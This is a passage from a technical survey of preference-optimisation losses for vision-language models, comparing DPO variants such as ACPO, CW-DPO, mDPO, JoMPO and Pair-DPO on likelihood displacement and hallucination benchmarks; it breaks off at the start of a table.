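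### The shared-token argument

Suppose the chosen caption is "A brown dog sleeps on a red sofa" and the rejected one is "A brown dog sleeps on a blue sofa". DPO lowers the log-probability of the whole rejected caption, although the dog and the sofa are both in the picture. Huang and colleagues argue that the model then assigns less probability to words the image supports and relies on language patterns instead, which they call visual anchor collapse.

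This simple version of the argument is wrong about most of the caption. The first six words are the same in both captions, and the model predicts each from the same image and preceding text, so DPO's upward and downward pushes on them cancel exactly. Interference can start only where the captions diverge. "Sofa" follows "red" in one and "blue" in the other, so the two pushes on it no longer cancel, and making "sofa" less likely after "blue" can also make it less likely after "red". Longer answers are more prone to this interference because they often diverge early and then mention the same objects in different sentences.

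Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when the downward drag wins. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. One small DPO step changes those log-probabilities by about

chosen: C(‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

rejected: C(g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²),

where C is a positive number that depends on the step size and the current margin. The chosen answer becomes less likely whenever the overlap g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². In simplified settings, Yuan and colleagues proved that the overlap grows as the answers share more tokens. They also observed that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, which makes a joint fall more likely than a joint rise.

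Shared words cannot be the whole cause, since Razin and colleagues found displacement with one-word answers such as "Yes" and "No". *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied structured records in which the right and wrong versions differ by only a few labels. It showed that even where the versions differ, DPO can make a correct but uncertain label less likely while widening the overall margin.

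### A fixed coefficient and a moving one

The simplest way to weaken the push is to multiply the rejected reward by a constant c below 1:

L = −log σ(r⁺ − c r⁻).

This is the loss that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, proposed for text-only models. Huang and colleagues describe it as adding a fixed offset, but the published formula multiplies. To see its effect, suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so that the overlap is 1.2. One step then produces these changes in log-probability, in units of C:

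| Coefficient c | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −2.80 |
| 0.95 | −0.14 | −2.60 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| 0.25 | +0.70 | +0.20 |

Reducing c slightly slows the fall in the chosen answer's likelihood but doesn't stop it, while reducing it a lot makes both the chosen and rejected answers more likely. Yang and colleagues proved that, when the overlap is positive, a step with c below 1 leaves the chosen answer more likely than a DPO step would, though usually with a smaller margin. The overlap was positive for 71.4% of the test pairs they examined with Llama 3-8B. They recommend keeping c close to 1.

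ACPO recalculates the coefficient during training. It first sets a target for the margin that grows with the number of tokens in the two answers:

τ = 0.1 × (|y⁺| + |y⁻|).

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long answers accumulate larger rewards than short ones, and a single fixed target would be too easy for them. ACPO then looks for the coefficient α at which r⁺ − α r⁻ equals the target, which gives

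α = (r⁺ − τ) / r⁻.

If the chosen reward is +10, the rejected reward is −20 and the answers have 200 tokens in all, the target is 20 and α is (10 − 20) / (−20) = 0.5. The full margin of 30 exceeds the target, so half of the rejected reward is enough to reach it.

The formula for α needs limits. With the same target, a chosen reward of +5 and a rejected reward of −10 would give an α of 1.5, which would push against the rejected answer harder than DPO does. Rewards of +25 and −20 would give an α of −0.25, and the loss would favour the rejected answer. Huang and colleagues therefore clamp α between 0 and 1 in the definition, and between 0.3 and 0.95 in their experiments.

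They also apply a stop-gradient to α, so the training software treats it as a constant when computing the update. Without the stop-gradient, r⁺ − α r⁻ would equal τ by construction whenever α was within its limits. The loss would then be constant, and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

### ACPO on InternVL3

Huang and colleagues started from the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3-Instruct, which had been through SFT but no preference training. They trained for one epoch on about 320,000 private pairs. In the caption pairs, GPT-4o wrote the chosen caption and the SFT model wrote the rejected one, sometimes by continuing a truncated version of the chosen caption, with or without the image. In other pairs, the chosen answer was correct and the rejected one wrong, or the chosen answer followed a formatting instruction that the rejected one ignored.

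In the 14B model, the reward for chosen answers ended near +10 under ACPO, compared with +2 under DPO. The margin was also slightly wider under ACPO, at 30 compared with 27. The trade-off that Yang and colleagues proved for a single step did not appear over the full training run. DPO-Shift, with its coefficient fixed at 0.95, raised the chosen reward about half as much as ACPO did.

The comparison on POPE, the yes-or-no hallucination test, includes two further baselines. IPO uses a squared loss with a fixed target margin, and *β-DPO* (2024) adjusts β for each batch, which changes the push on both answers equally.

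| Method | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| β-DPO | 87.23 | 79.99 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

The fixed coefficient achieved nine-tenths of ACPO's advantage over DPO at 14B, but almost none of it at 8B. The adaptive coefficient may matter more for the smaller model, but single training runs could also differ this much by chance. Huang and colleagues report that ACPO's gains over DPO on the main hallucination benchmarks are statistically significant, but their significance test resamples benchmark results, so it doesn't measure variation between training runs.

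ACPO improved instruction following as well as hallucination scores. On MM-IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions about images, ACPO raised the 14B model's score from 0.480 to 0.570, while DPO raised it to 0.500. The length-scaled target seems to contribute separately. When a fixed target replaced it, the POPE score fell only to 88.51, but the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 0.830 to 0.808.

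### Whether excessive pressure explains the damage

DPO's loss does not limit the push against rejected answers, but the factor σ(−margin) in its gradient shrinks that push rapidly as the margin grows. At DPO's final average margin of about 27, the factor is 2 × 10⁻¹². If all 320,000 pairs had that margin, their combined push would be about a millionth of one pair's push at the start of training. Any push that remained late in the run must have come from pairs with margins far below the average, including some that the model still ranked wrongly.

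How ACPO computes its coefficient therefore matters. The published formula is for a single pair. If the software applies it that way, a lagging pair keeps a coefficient of 0.95 as long as its rejected reward is negative, because it has not met its target. Unless the answers are very short, the coefficient drops only for pairs whose gradients have nearly vanished. But Huang and colleagues also say that they compute the coefficient per batch. In that case, a batch that meets its target on average would get a low coefficient, which would benefit the lagging pairs in it. The method is far more likely to work as they describe if the coefficient is computed per batch.

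The coefficient can also be low for a reason unrelated to the target, namely that both rewards are positive, as they may be early in training. With rewards of +3 and +1 and a target of 20, for example, the formula gives −17 and the clamp raises it to 0.3. The push against the rejected answer is then weakest before the model has learned the pair. Huang and colleagues analyse only the case where the rejected reward is negative.

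What all these coefficients change is the balance between the two forces. The quantity inside the loss can be rewritten as

r⁺ − α r⁻ = α(r⁺ − r⁻) + (1 − α) r⁺.

The first part is DPO's margin. The second is ACPO's imitation term, which rewards making the chosen answer more likely regardless of what happens to the rejected one. In the sofa captions, a coefficient of 0.5 gives the six shared opening words a net upward push, whereas DPO gives them none. The absolute push against the rejected answer may still be stronger under ACPO than under DPO, because the smaller coefficient also shrinks the margin, which increases the pair's weight in the update. At rewards of +10 and −20, the push is about 11,000 times as strong under ACPO, though negligible under both.

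The most informative baseline would therefore have been DPO with an ordinary imitation loss, but Huang and colleagues did not run one. They also did not compare ACPO with MPO, which InternVL3's developers had already applied to the same model family. GPT-4o wrote the chosen captions, so imitating them more strongly could improve the model even if DPO's push against rejected answers did no harm. ACPO's coefficient never exceeds the 0.95 used in the DPO-Shift baseline, so ACPO's advantage could come from a lower average coefficient rather than from well-timed changes to it. A run with the coefficient fixed at 0.5 would have helped to test this.

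The evidence that visual anchors collapse is more limited than the benchmark evidence. Huang and colleagues measured the model's attention to image tokens during generation and found an average lead of 4.66% for ACPO over DPO. They present this as a representative case and acknowledge that the collapse does not occur in every answer.

### CW-DPO: easing off when the rejected answer is already unlikely

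A rejected answer can be so improbable that lowering its probability further teaches the model little. *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Cai et al., CVPR 2026) attributes instability to these easy negatives. Because probabilities sum to one, suppressing these answers moves probability elsewhere, mostly to whatever the model already favours. The model becomes overconfident and its wording less varied. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes it from a general downward drift in the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers, which ACPO addresses.

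CW-DPO (cooling-weighted DPO) has two stages. The first, on 75% of the data, combines SFT with "gentle negatives", captions that contain small errors:

L = −log π(y⁺|x) + λ max(0, C + log π(y⁻|x)).

Here C is a threshold and λ a weight. The second term is gentle because it pushes the wrong caption's log-probability down only until it reaches −C, then switches off. It penalises wrong captions only for being too likely, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as keeping them from becoming too unlikely.

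The second stage uses the remaining 25% of the data and the same form of loss as DPO-Shift, with a coefficient that depends on the rejected answer's own probability:

w = σ((ℓ − ℓ₀) / T).

ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected answer, ℓ₀ is the level below which it counts as easy, and T sets how sharply the weight changes. Take ℓ₀ = −2 and T = 0.5 as an illustration. A rejected answer whose tokens have a typical probability of 37% (ℓ = −1) gets a weight of 0.88. One with a typical probability of 2% (ℓ = −4) gets 0.018.

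As with ACPO, the lower weight changes the balance between the pull towards the chosen answer and the push against the rejected one more than it changes the push itself. Suppose the rejected answer has a reward of −5 and the chosen answer a reward of 0. Under DPO, the gradient factor is only 0.007 because the pair is already well separated. Cooling shrinks the apparent margin from 5 to 0.09 and raises the factor to 0.48. The pull towards the chosen answer becomes about 70 times as strong as under DPO, while the push against the rejected one grows only slightly, so the model is in effect trained to imitate the chosen answer in an easy pair.

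Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and averaged the results over five runs. CIDEr, the main measure for the COCO captioning test, scores how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Version | COCO, CIDEr | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |
| CW-DPO with a constant weight | 141.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
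| CW-DPO without the second stage | 140.7 | 72.9 | 86.7 |
| CW-DPO without the first stage | 137.6 | 71.8 | 86.3 |
| CW-DPO without filtering easy negatives | 137.4 | 73.4 | 87.4 |

The first stage alone accounts for about two-thirds of the captioning gain over SFT. The adaptive weight, which gives the method its name, adds 1.1 points of CIDEr over a constant weight, while filtering out very easy negatives adds 5.2. The larger gain from filtering is less surprising if the weight turns pairs with very easy negatives into imitation examples than if it already cancels the effect of those negatives.

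A separate experiment gives more direct evidence on squeezing. After training on 10,000 simple captions, the DPO model often put more than 80% of the probability on a single next token, compared with 50–60% for the CW-DPO model. The gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.25 under DPO but stayed at 0.08–0.10 under CW-DPO. The full method therefore curbs overconfidence, regardless of how much each part contributes.

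### Which changes to the loss prevent displacement

Theoretical work on text-only models explains why such different methods can have similar effects. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, showed that any loss based on the two log-probabilities moves the model along the same two gradients, g⁺ and g⁻. The choice of loss determines only the weights on them, d⁺ for the pull on the chosen answer and d⁻ for the push on the rejected one. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients and is positive, a small step lowers the rejected answer without lowering the chosen one when

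ρ‖g⁻‖ / ‖g⁺‖ ≤ d⁺/d⁻ ≤ ‖g⁻‖ / (ρ‖g⁺‖).

Both answers become less likely when the ratio is below this band and more likely when it is above. In the earlier example, with lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band. A coefficient of 0.5 gives a ratio of 2, which is inside the band, while 0.25 gives 4, which is above it. MPO changes this ratio through its imitation loss. For a 200-token chosen answer, the ratio rises from 1.1 at a margin of 0 to about 3.4 at a margin of 5.

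The band narrows as the gradients align and closes when ρ reaches 1. For two captions that differ by one word, there may be almost no loss setting that separates them cleanly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* handles such pairs without a margin loss by trying small random changes to the model, checking whether each makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combining the results into an update.

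Chen and colleagues turned their condition into a correction that steers the ratio towards the middle of the band. Adding it to DPO on Mistral-7B raised the average score over six tests from 24.3 to 36.4. Models trained with most of the other losses already scored about 36 without the correction, so it mainly fixed a failed run. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had not failed, the gain was 0.5 points.

Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The KL penalty corresponds to the function t log t, where t is an answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. This function is lowest at t = 0.37, which gives their 37% ceiling on the probability of answers in the dataset. They proved that a penalty can prevent displacement only if its function is lowest at t = 1 or above, but they have not shown that meeting this condition is sufficient.

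Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses (log t)²/2 and replaces the implicit reward β log t with β (log t)/t. With β at 0.01, a fall of 5 in the rejected answer's log-probability adds 7.4 to the margin, compared with 0.05 under DPO. The loss is therefore close to zero after a modest fall, which limits the push more directly than ACPO does. Chosen answers still became less likely in their experiments, but by less than under DPO. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it through the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

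All these methods apply one weight to a whole answer, although the damage may be concentrated in a few words. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens whose probability collapses. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead weights each token separately, and penalises a rejected token less if suppressing it would conflict with learning the chosen answer. Token-level weights fit the shared-token argument better than a single coefficient does, because they can reduce the penalty on "sofa" while still penalising "blue".

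### Whether every fall in chosen probability is harmful

The theory's conditions predict whether a chosen answer will become less likely, but they do not predict the quality of the text that replaces it, so they do not imply that a fall is harmful in itself. Chen and colleagues call preserving the chosen answer "not universally optimal", and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) follows Razin and colleagues in treating only some displacement as harmful.

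SquaredPO shows that the probability of the chosen answers can be a poor guide to quality. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those of the untrained model. After one epoch, DPO had lowered the chosen answers' probability more than SquaredPO had, but with little visible harm, as DPO won 51.8% of comparisons and SquaredPO won 50.8%. After four epochs with the same data and β, DPO won only 34.7%, while SquaredPO won 51.0%. Most preference training for vision-language models, including ACPO and MPO, lasts one epoch.

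A stable probability for the chosen answer does not guarantee a healthy model either. *ECHO* (2026) describes a collapse in which preference training makes a model produce tokens to which it originally assigned extremely low probability. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen answer did not prevent this. The squeezing effect cannot explain the collapse, because it favours tokens that were likely from the start.

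How much a fall in the chosen answer's probability matters depends partly on who wrote the answer. Yuan and colleagues argue that the probability should rise, or at least hold, when the answer comes from a stronger model or a human expert, since the developer wants the model to write that kind of answer. When both answers are samples from the model in training, they consider the ideal behaviour unclear, because the chosen answer may only be the better of two mediocre attempts. Huang and colleagues' GPT-4o captions belong to the first case, so it was reasonable for them to worry about a falling chosen reward. The InternVL2 models wrote the chosen answers in MPO's dataset themselves, so these are closer to the second case.

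## Making the preference depend on the image

Imitation losses and limits on how strongly training pushes against rejected answers would work the same way in a text-only model. *mDPO* describes a fault that only multimodal models can have, which it calls unconditional preference, in which the model learns the preference from the text alone.

The first evidence for this diagnosis came from a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Bunny-3B, a small open vision-language model, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, which is scored from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

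The result is suggestive but not conclusive. DPO with images raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so the images could explain only a small improvement. Two runs can also reach the same score by learning different things.

The DPO loss does, however, allow a model to learn a preference that ignores the image. Write r(v, y) for the implicit reward of answer y given the image v and the question. The loss falls as r(v, y⁺) rises relative to r(v, y⁻), whatever causes the gap. If the rejected answers in a dataset tend to be vaguer, or to mention objects that models often invent, a model can widen the gap from the words alone. The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so a model that learns a purely textual preference keeps whatever use of the image it had before, but gains nothing from the images in the preference data.

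### Text-only gains during training

Chen and Li (2026) give more direct evidence in *Language Bias in LVLMs*. They tracked how much likelier an answer became during training, both when the model had the image and when it had only the question. The two gains were nearly identical while LLaVA-1.5-7B was being instruction-tuned. During preference training on RLHF-V, a set of about 5,700 pairs, the gain for chosen answers became larger without the image than with it.

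Some text-only gain is harmless, because a model that learns the style of the chosen answers will assign them higher probability with or without the image. But if the text-only gain is larger than the gain with the image, the image helps the model predict the answer less than it did before training. On this dataset, preference training therefore reduced the image's contribution.

Chen and Li also had people count the errors in descriptions of 100 photographs. Compared with the instruction-tuned model, the DPO model invented fewer objects but made more mistakes in nearly every other category (attributes, states, numbers, actions and relations). They think the model had copied the language of the preference data without attending more closely to the images.

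### The three terms of mDPO

The remedy in *mDPO* adds two terms to the DPO loss. Write v′ for a rejected image, one that fits the chosen answer less well than v does. The loss for one example is

L(mDPO) = L(DPO) + L(image) + L(anchor), where

L(DPO) = −log σ(r(v, y⁺) − r(v, y⁻))

L(image) = −log σ(r(v, y⁺) − r(v′, y⁺))

L(anchor) = −log σ(r(v, y⁺) − δ).

The DPO term compares two answers to the same image, while the image term compares two images for the same answer. Because the answer is the same, its wording cannot produce a difference in reward. If the reward does not depend on the image, both images get the same reward and the loss for this term stays at log 2 (about 0.693), however strong the textual preference becomes.

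The anchor penalises a low reward for the chosen answer. It has the form of the first half of MPO's quality loss, but with δ fixed at 0 instead of changing with the model. Chen and Li call the same term margin loss. An anchor does not prevent text-only drift, which appears in their curves even though the runs included this term. A model can satisfy the anchor by making the chosen answer more likely from the question alone.

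Three invented cases illustrate the division of labour between the terms.

| What the model has learned | r(v, y⁺) | r(v, y⁻) | r(v′, y⁺) | DPO term | Image term | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference that ignores the image | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.693 | 0.049 |
| A preference that depends on the image | 3 | −3 | −1 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.049 |
| The same, but the chosen answer has become less likely | −2 | −8 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 2.127 |

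The DPO term is the same in all three cases. The image term detects the first problem but not the last, because it too depends only on a difference between rewards. A model can lower the image term by making the chosen answer less likely under both images, as long as the likelihood falls more under the rejected image.

By default, the rejected image is a random crop of less than 20% of the original. This seems to mean that less than 20% is kept, since the paper describes the crop as having too little visual information. An unrelated photograph would be easier to distinguish from the original. If the chosen answer describes two dogs on a beach and the rejected image shows a kitchen, the model can lower the loss by responding to the general scene. A crop of the beach photograph has the same light, colours and setting, and perhaps one of the dogs, so the model has to respond to what is missing.

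### Results and ablations on Bunny-3B

Bunny scored 2.96 on MMHal-Bench after training with mDPO, compared with 2.28 after DPO on the same data. On Object HalBench, 27.0% of its responses contained an error after mDPO, compared with 44.3% after DPO and 43.0% before preference training. Experts who compared the answers from the two methods on MMHal-Bench rated mDPO's as good or better in 89% of cases.

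About half of the gain on MMHal-Bench comes from one of its eight categories, questions with a false premise about the image. The score in that category rose from 1.50 to 4.17, while scores for questions about attributes and surroundings fell slightly. This fits the diagnosis, since a model that relies on the text will tend to answer as if the premise were true.

Coverage on AMBER, the share of the objects in an image that the model's descriptions mention, also fell, from 74.1% under DPO to 67.4% under mDPO. *mDPO* describes the loss as minor compared with the drop in hallucination, but the two may be connected, because a model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to be wrong. Mentioning fewer objects cannot alone explain the improvement, since the error rate per mentioned object on Object HalBench also fell, from 7.6% to 4.6%. However, a model that mentioned only the most obvious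 objects would improve on both measures. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, coverage fell from 55.1% to 52.4%, still slightly above the 51.8% measured before preference optimisation.

The researchers also removed each term in turn and tried other kinds of rejected image.

| Version | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, % of responses with an error |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
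| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| mDPO (all three terms) | 2.96 | 27.0 |
| mDPO with a crop of 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7 |
| mDPO with a distorted copy of the image | 2.82 | 32.3 |
| mDPO with an unrelated image | 2.81 | 40.7 |

*mDPO* concludes that the image term matters most, and on its own it does raise the MMHal-Bench score more than the anchor does (0.22 against 0.08). But the two terms together raise the score by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. The third case in the earlier table suggests that this is because the anchor stops the model from lowering the image loss by making the chosen answer unlikely everywhere.

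The choice of rejected image matters as much as the term itself. When the rejected images were unrelated, the error rate on Object HalBench was no better than with the anchor alone, although the MMHal-Bench score still improved. Adding anchors to lower the rewards of the rejected answer and the rejected image did not clearly help, and using both of these anchors raised the error rate to 34.7%.

### Whether the model learns to detect damage

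A cropped or blurred image differs from an intact one in ways unrelated to its subject. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, object that a model trained on such contrasts may learn to avoid degraded images instead of using the content of intact ones. It could then satisfy the image term by detecting signs of editing.

One way round this is to keep damaged images out of the loss. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MBPO, which uses them only to produce rejected answers. The method adjusts each image's pixels in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the correct answer less likely, and the model then answers the question from the altered image. When asked about the landmarks in one such picture, Qwen2-VL-7B named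 the Colosseum and the Pantheon, whereas with random noise it mentioned only a castle. During training the model sees the original image with both answers, so it has no damage to detect.

To choose the correct answers, Liu and colleagues calculated how much more likely each answer was with its image than with a blank image, and kept 10,000 examples where the difference was large. They then used a form of reinforcement learning to reward the correct answers and penalise the rejected ones. In their full method, they combined these examples with questions for which the model generated new answers during training.

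On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training on the prepared pairs alone cut the response error rate on Object HalBench from 14.1% to 7.5%, while training on pairs made with random noise cut it only to 12.4%. On MMHal-Bench, the two kinds of pair gave almost the same score, and both were below the model's score before preference training. The correct answers come from an instruction dataset and the rejected ones from the model, so the model could still learn to tell them apart by style, without using the image.

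Kim and Yoon instead used real images. They searched about 17 million pictures for pairs that CLIP treats as nearly identical but that another vision model, DINOv2, treats as different. One pair shows a monarch butterfly on orange flowers, facing left in one picture and right in the other. GPT-4o wrote a shared question and an answer for each image. Their method, JoMPO (joint multimodal preference optimisation), ranks three conditions for each answer. The answer should be likeliest with its own image, less likely with no image, and least likely with the contradictory one. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the implicit rewards under these conditions, the ranking loss is

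L(rank) = −log(e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))) − log(e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + e^(s₃))).

JoMPO also applies ordinary DPO in both directions, so "facing left" is the chosen answer for one picture and the rejected answer for the other. If the model prefers one answer by a margin d regardless of the image, the two DPO terms add to −log σ(d) − log σ(−d). That sum is lowest when d is zero, so a purely textual preference can only raise the DPO loss.

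With 5,000 such pairs, JoMPO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's error rate on Object HalBench from 55.7% to 12.3%. On the same data, DPO reduced it to 28.3%, and DPO with a cropped-image term reduced it to 26.0%. But real contrast images contributed little by themselves. When Kim and Yoon varied only the rejected image in the simpler method, the model scored 2.44 on MMHal-Bench with a real contrast image and 2.42 with a crop, and its hallucination rate was the same. Most of JoMPO's advantage therefore probably comes from the ranking and the two-way comparison. Removing both lowered its score from 2.77 to 2.36.

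### Real pairs with opposite findings

Pathology is a harder test, because a model can often guess a plausible diagnosis from the question. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models questions about cancer in lymph nodes, showing them a blank image, a whole slide of tissue, or the region an expert had marked as diseased. Most models gave nearly the same answers in all three conditions.

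Their remedy, Pair-DPO, uses two real slides from different patients with the same type of cancer, prepared at the same institution. According to the pathology reports, a finding such as necrosis (dead tissue) is present in slide A and absent in slide B. If y(A) and y(B) are the correct answers, the loss is

L(pair) = −½ log σ(r(A, y(A)) − r(B, y(A))) − ½ log σ(r(B, y(B)) − r(A, y(B))).

Each half compares the same answer on two slides, as mDPO's image term does. Anything the slides have in common cancels, including the question, how often the finding occurs in that cancer and the institution's staining style. Neither slide has been edited, so the model has no signs of editing to exploit.

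For comparison, Zhang and colleagues built mDPO-style pairs by removing relevant tiles from a slide. They measured sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 2, as the total change in the model's answer probabilities between two real slides with opposite findings. They also checked how often changed answers moved in the right direction, which would happen half the time by chance.

| Training | Sensitivity | Changes in the right direction |
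|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.072 | 59.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.084 | 60.5% |
| Fine-tuning and tile-removal pairs | 0.090 | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuning and real pairs | 0.108 | 65.5% |
| Tile-removal pairs only | 0.067 | 57.7% |
| Real pairs only | 0.190 | 64.8% |

Training only on tile-removal pairs did not make the model more sensitive to real findings, and the slight fall in sensitivity is within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise the gaps left by the missing tiles, as the objection predicts. The experiment does not show this directly. It also somewhat favours Pair-DPO, because the sensitivity test uses the same kind of contrast as Pair-DPO's training data. Even so, tile removal clearly failed to teach the model what the researchers intended.

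These results are hard to reconcile with those for photographs, where crops worked about as well as real contrasts. The type of image may explain the difference. Cropping can remove a dog from a photograph entirely, but tumour grade and invasion appear as patterns spread through tissue, and a slide with missing tiles looks unlike any real slide. The tests also differ, because MMHal-Bench does not measure how a model's answer changes when the relevant detail changes.

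Zhang and colleagues then tried Pair-DPO on photographs, with eight general-purpose models. They used NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that have different correct answers. A group of two questions about the same two images counts as correct only if all four answers are right. Pair-DPO raised this score by 6.3 to 13.9 points over the untrained models. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised it by 5.1 to 10.0 points, so the preference loss added between 0.1 and 4.3 points. The loss had a clearer effect on sensitivity, which was 6% to 25% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Results were generally weakest when the rejected images looked similar but did not have a different correct answer.

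### Strengthening the evidence

Other methods reward a model for becoming more confident when it receives better evidence. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) noticed that models often attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. Enlarging the region that LLaVA-1.5 attended to raised its accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, from 49.3% to 58.1%. They infer that many hallucinations occur because models don't rely enough on visible evidence.

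Their method, OPPO (oriented pickup preference optimisation), compares one correct answer under three versions of the image. Write v↑ for a version that enlarges the relevant region and v↓ for one blurred with heavy noise. With separate values of β for the two comparisons, the evidence loss is

L(evidence) = −log σ(r(v↑, y⁺) − r(v, y⁺)) − log σ(r(v, y⁺) − r(v↓, y⁺)).

OPPO adds this evidence loss to DPO, along with terms that emphasise the words that differ between the two answers and that limit drift at each token. On LLaVA-NeXT, the full method reduced the error rate on Object HalBench from 11.3% to 4.3%. Removing the evidence loss raised the rate to 9.0%, a larger increase than removing any other part.

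The objection about damage applies here too, since a model could learn to recognise noise or the distortion that enlargement produces. A test that Zou and colleagues designed to check the effect of faulty attention maps also bears on this. They shifted the maps at random, so that training enlarged irrelevant regions. The error rate rose to 7.5%, leaving about a third of the evidence loss's benefit. If the model had learned only to recognise distortion, the location of the enlarged region should not have mattered. The remaining benefit may come from the noisy images, which the test did not change.

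C2-DPO (context-calibrated DPO) also adds evidence, but in the form of text. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, supplied an accurate caption with each image and measured how much it widened the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. After DPO and two of its variants, the change was close to zero. Models with a larger change hallucinated less. Write M for the margin with the caption and M′ for the margin without it. The loss is

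L(C2-DPO) = −log σ(M) − λ₁ log σ(M − M′) − λ₂ log σ(M′),

with both weights between 0.3 and 0.5. The middle term rewards the model for using the caption. The last term stops it from widening the gap simply by getting worse without the caption. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full loss lowered the error rate on Object HalBench from 5.9% to 4.8%. The middle term alone left it at 5.9%, and the last term alone raised it to 7.1%.

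These results are weaker evidence about image use, because a model can use a caption without drawing on the image. When Ko and colleagues removed the image instead of the caption in the comparison, Qwen2-VL-2B still improved on Object HalBench. But its hallucination rate on AMBER was 18.2%, higher than the 17.5% without the added terms and the 16.1% when the caption was removed. They suggest that the image is the main source of evidence and has to be kept as a stable reference.

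### Whether to penalise prior knowledge

Chen and Li directly penalise gains that come from the text alone. Their language bias penalty is −log σ(−r(∅, y)), where r(∅, y) is the implicit reward of answer y when the model receives no image. The penalty grows as the answer becomes more likely given only the question.

LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on the RLHF-V pairs, scored 2.11 on MMHal-Bench with DPO alone, 2.42 with the margin loss added, and 2.91 with both the margin loss and the penalty. With 10,000 pairs from another dataset, VLFeedback, the penalty raised the score only from 2.77 to 2.82. The margin loss, not the penalty, seems to have protected general abilities. Accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their photographs, was 45.0% after DPO alone, 53.1% with the margin loss and 53.3% with both.

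The penalty applies to every text-only gain, although some of what a model learns from text is true and useful. Zhang and colleagues note that doctors, for example, combine what they see with how common a condition is. Pair-DPO cancels the effect of such knowledge within each comparison instead of penalising it. Their final model answered 57.8% of one set of questions correctly with a blank slide, more than any other model in the comparison, and 67.4% with the real one. SlideChat, an earlier pathology model, scored 41.0% and 44.7%, so a model can have more prior knowledge and still benefit more from the image.

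### Weaker gains on newer models

The gains from mDPO on Bunny and LLaVA-1.5 have not carried over reliably to stronger models. Zou and colleagues retrained several methods on the same 8,000 examples. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DPO lowered the error rate on Object HalBench from 40.7% to 38.5%, while mDPO lowered it only to 39.2%. The two methods scored within 0.01 of each other on MMHal-Bench. OPPO did better on Object HalBench, at 35.8%, but its lead was much smaller than on the older LLaVA-1.5. Either Qwen2.5-VL already relied on the image more, or randomly degrading the image no longer gave a useful contrast.

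Training a model to depend on the image can also make it worse at tasks that require close looking. On KIE-HVQA, which tests the reading of text in documents, the model's accuracy fell from 43.5% to 29.0% after DPO, 27.8% after mDPO and 31.6% after OPPO. Zou and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the test's long and complicated instructions. JoMPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA from 68.5% to 63.7%, although it improved results on five other general and visual tests. Many ScienceQA questions depend more on knowledge than on a picture, and Kim and Yoon attribute the drop to their method's emphasis on fine visual detail.

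## Changing the training pairs instead of the loss

DPO can give very different results with the same loss and number of pairs. At Apple, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three public datasets (*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, 2024). They scored hallucination with a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge also sees the image, and helpfulness with LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about pictures.

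| Training pairs | MMHal-Bench, judge sees image | LLaVA-Bench | MMVet |
|---|---|---|---|
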